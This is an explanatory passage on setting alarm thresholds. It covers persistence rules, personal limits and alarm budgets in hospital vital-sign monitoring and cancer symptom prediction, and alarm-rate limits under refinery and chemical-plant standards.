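*Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring* (van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2021) measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed warnings on a surgical ward in Amsterdam. Sensors recorded the heart rate, breathing rate and temperature of 39 patients every two minutes. The standard system raised an alarm when a reading stayed outside its normal range for seven measurements in a row, or 14 minutes. The researchers replayed the recordings with a rule that required 12 measurements, or 24 minutes. Alarms fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.25 per patient per day,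 while the system gave early warning of 6 of the 18 complications instead of 7.

Waiting ten extra minutes matters little for an infection that develops over a day, but could be fatal for a patient who has stopped breathing. A ward can use a short waiting time for extreme readings and a long one for mildly abnormal readings.

### Thresholds fitted to the person or the situation

The same reading can be normal for one person and dangerous for another. Setting the threshold relative to each person's usual readings removes the variation between people, which can raise d′ without a new sensor. Suppose patients' average heart rates have a standard deviation of 10 beats a minute, each patient's rate has a standard deviation of 5 around their average, and an infection adds 20 beats. Then d′ is about 1.8 with one threshold for everyone and 4 with a threshold relative to each patient's average.

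This calculation assumes that the monitor knows each patient's healthy average. In the Amsterdam simulation, the researchers set personal limits from the first 24 hours of recordings after surgery, so that 1% of those readings fell below the lower limit and 1% above the upper one. A patient who spent that day resting would have narrow limits, and walking on the second day could push readings outside them. If a patient was already ill that day, readings caused by the illness would fall within the normal range.

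Van Rossum and colleagues also tried raising the upper limits during the day, when patients move around, and in the first four days after surgery, because high readings are expected at those times. They counted an alarm as an early warning if it came in the 24 hours before a complication was diagnosed and the complication could explain it.

| Rule | Complications with an early warning (of 18) | Alarms per patient per day | Alarms that were false |
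|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system | 7 (39%) | 0.49 | 59% |
| Longer persistence | 6 (33%) | 0.25 | 50% |
| Higher limits after surgery | 6 (33%) | 0.42 | 45% |
| Higher limits by day | 6 (33%) | 0.35 | 66% |
| Personal limits | 10 (56%) | 1.81 | 83% |
| Longer persistence and both sets of higher limits | 11 (61%) | 0.59 | 70% |

Personal limits gave more early warnings but almost quadrupled the alarms. The combination in the last row gave the most early warnings for a small increase in alarms. Over the whole study, it added about 20 false alarms and gave early warning of four more complications.

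This result is hard to explain, because each of the three changes makes the alarm rule stricter, and each one alone reduced both alarms and early warnings. Together they should not cause an alarm in a patient whose readings never met the original rule. They could split one long alarm into several, or delay an alarm until it fell within the 24 hours that counted as early, but neither would alert nurses to the danger any sooner. The researchers also chose the best of many combinations using the same 18 complications, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Testing the combination on new patients would show whether the gain is real.

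### Alarm budgets

An operator can also start from the number of alarms that staff can handle and set the threshold to match. Aagaard and colleagues describe a hospital that aimed for two alarms per patient per day among neurological patients. Over four rounds, the hospital adjusted the alarm thresholds and waiting times in response to staff feedback and reached 2.3 alarms. Calls to the emergency team fell compared with the five months before continuous monitoring began, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the alarm target from that of the monitoring itself.

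An alarm budget becomes harder to set when one system monitors several dangers. Yuan, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms*, predicted whether each of nine symptoms, such as pain or nausea, would get much worse in the 30 days after a cancer treatment. The team's cancer doctors chose to raise alarms for 10% of treatments, to balance finding high-risk patients against overloading staff. For nausea, this meant an alarm when the estimated risk was at least 22.9%. These alarms caught 34.5% of the cases in which nausea got much worse, and 28.5% of the alarms were correct.

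When alarms for each symptom were limited to 10% of treatments, 35.7% of treatments had at least one alarm. The figure would have been 61% if the alarms had been independent, but the same patients often had several. Yuan and colleagues then compared two ways of keeping the total to 10%. The first gave each symptom an equal share, 1.11%. Alarms became more reliable but caught fewer cases. The second used the same risk threshold, 41%, for every symptom and produced no alarms for nausea or anxiety, the symptoms that got worse least often.

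Under the expected-cost rule, a common risk threshold is best if the harm from a miss is the same for every symptom, and so is the harm from a false alarm. A threshold of 41% implies that a miss is about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, while the original threshold for nausea implies a ratio of about 3.4. If a cheap drug can prevent nausea, it should have a lower threshold than a symptom that doctors can do little about. Equal shares don't account for risk or harm, but they ensure that no symptom is left out.

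A fixed alarm budget also moves the threshold in the wrong direction when unsafe states become more common. For the monitor in the worked example, a budget of 100 alarms per 10,000 checks requires a threshold of 2.34. If unsafe states became ten times as common, the additional real alarms would force the operator to raise the threshold to about 2.46 to stay within the budget. Under the expected-cost rule, the best threshold would instead fall by about 1.15. An operator with an alarm budget therefore needs a plan for bringing in more staff when the risk rises.

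### Alarm limits in refineries and chemical plants

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have formal limits on how many alarms an operator should receive. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191 accept an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator, or roughly 150 a day. ISA-18.2 sets the most an operator can manage at about twice that rate. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood, which should occur less than 1% of the time.

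These limits are based on the time a person needs to notice an alarm, find the cause and respond. Alarm floods need their own limit because a single fault can set off dozens of alarms just when the operator most needs to think, and these bursts don't show up in a daily average. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in about 11 minutes.

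ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response, so engineers have a reason to remove signals that require none. They can also suppress alarms that just report the consequences of a known fault, and give only a small share of alarms the highest priority. Raising every threshold would also meet the limits, but it could hide real dangers.

The limits apply to the total alarms from everything one operator has to watch. At a threshold of 1, the monitor in the worked example would raise 228 false alarms a day, more than the recommended total for a whole plant. With the independent second check, about 11 a day would reach the operator.
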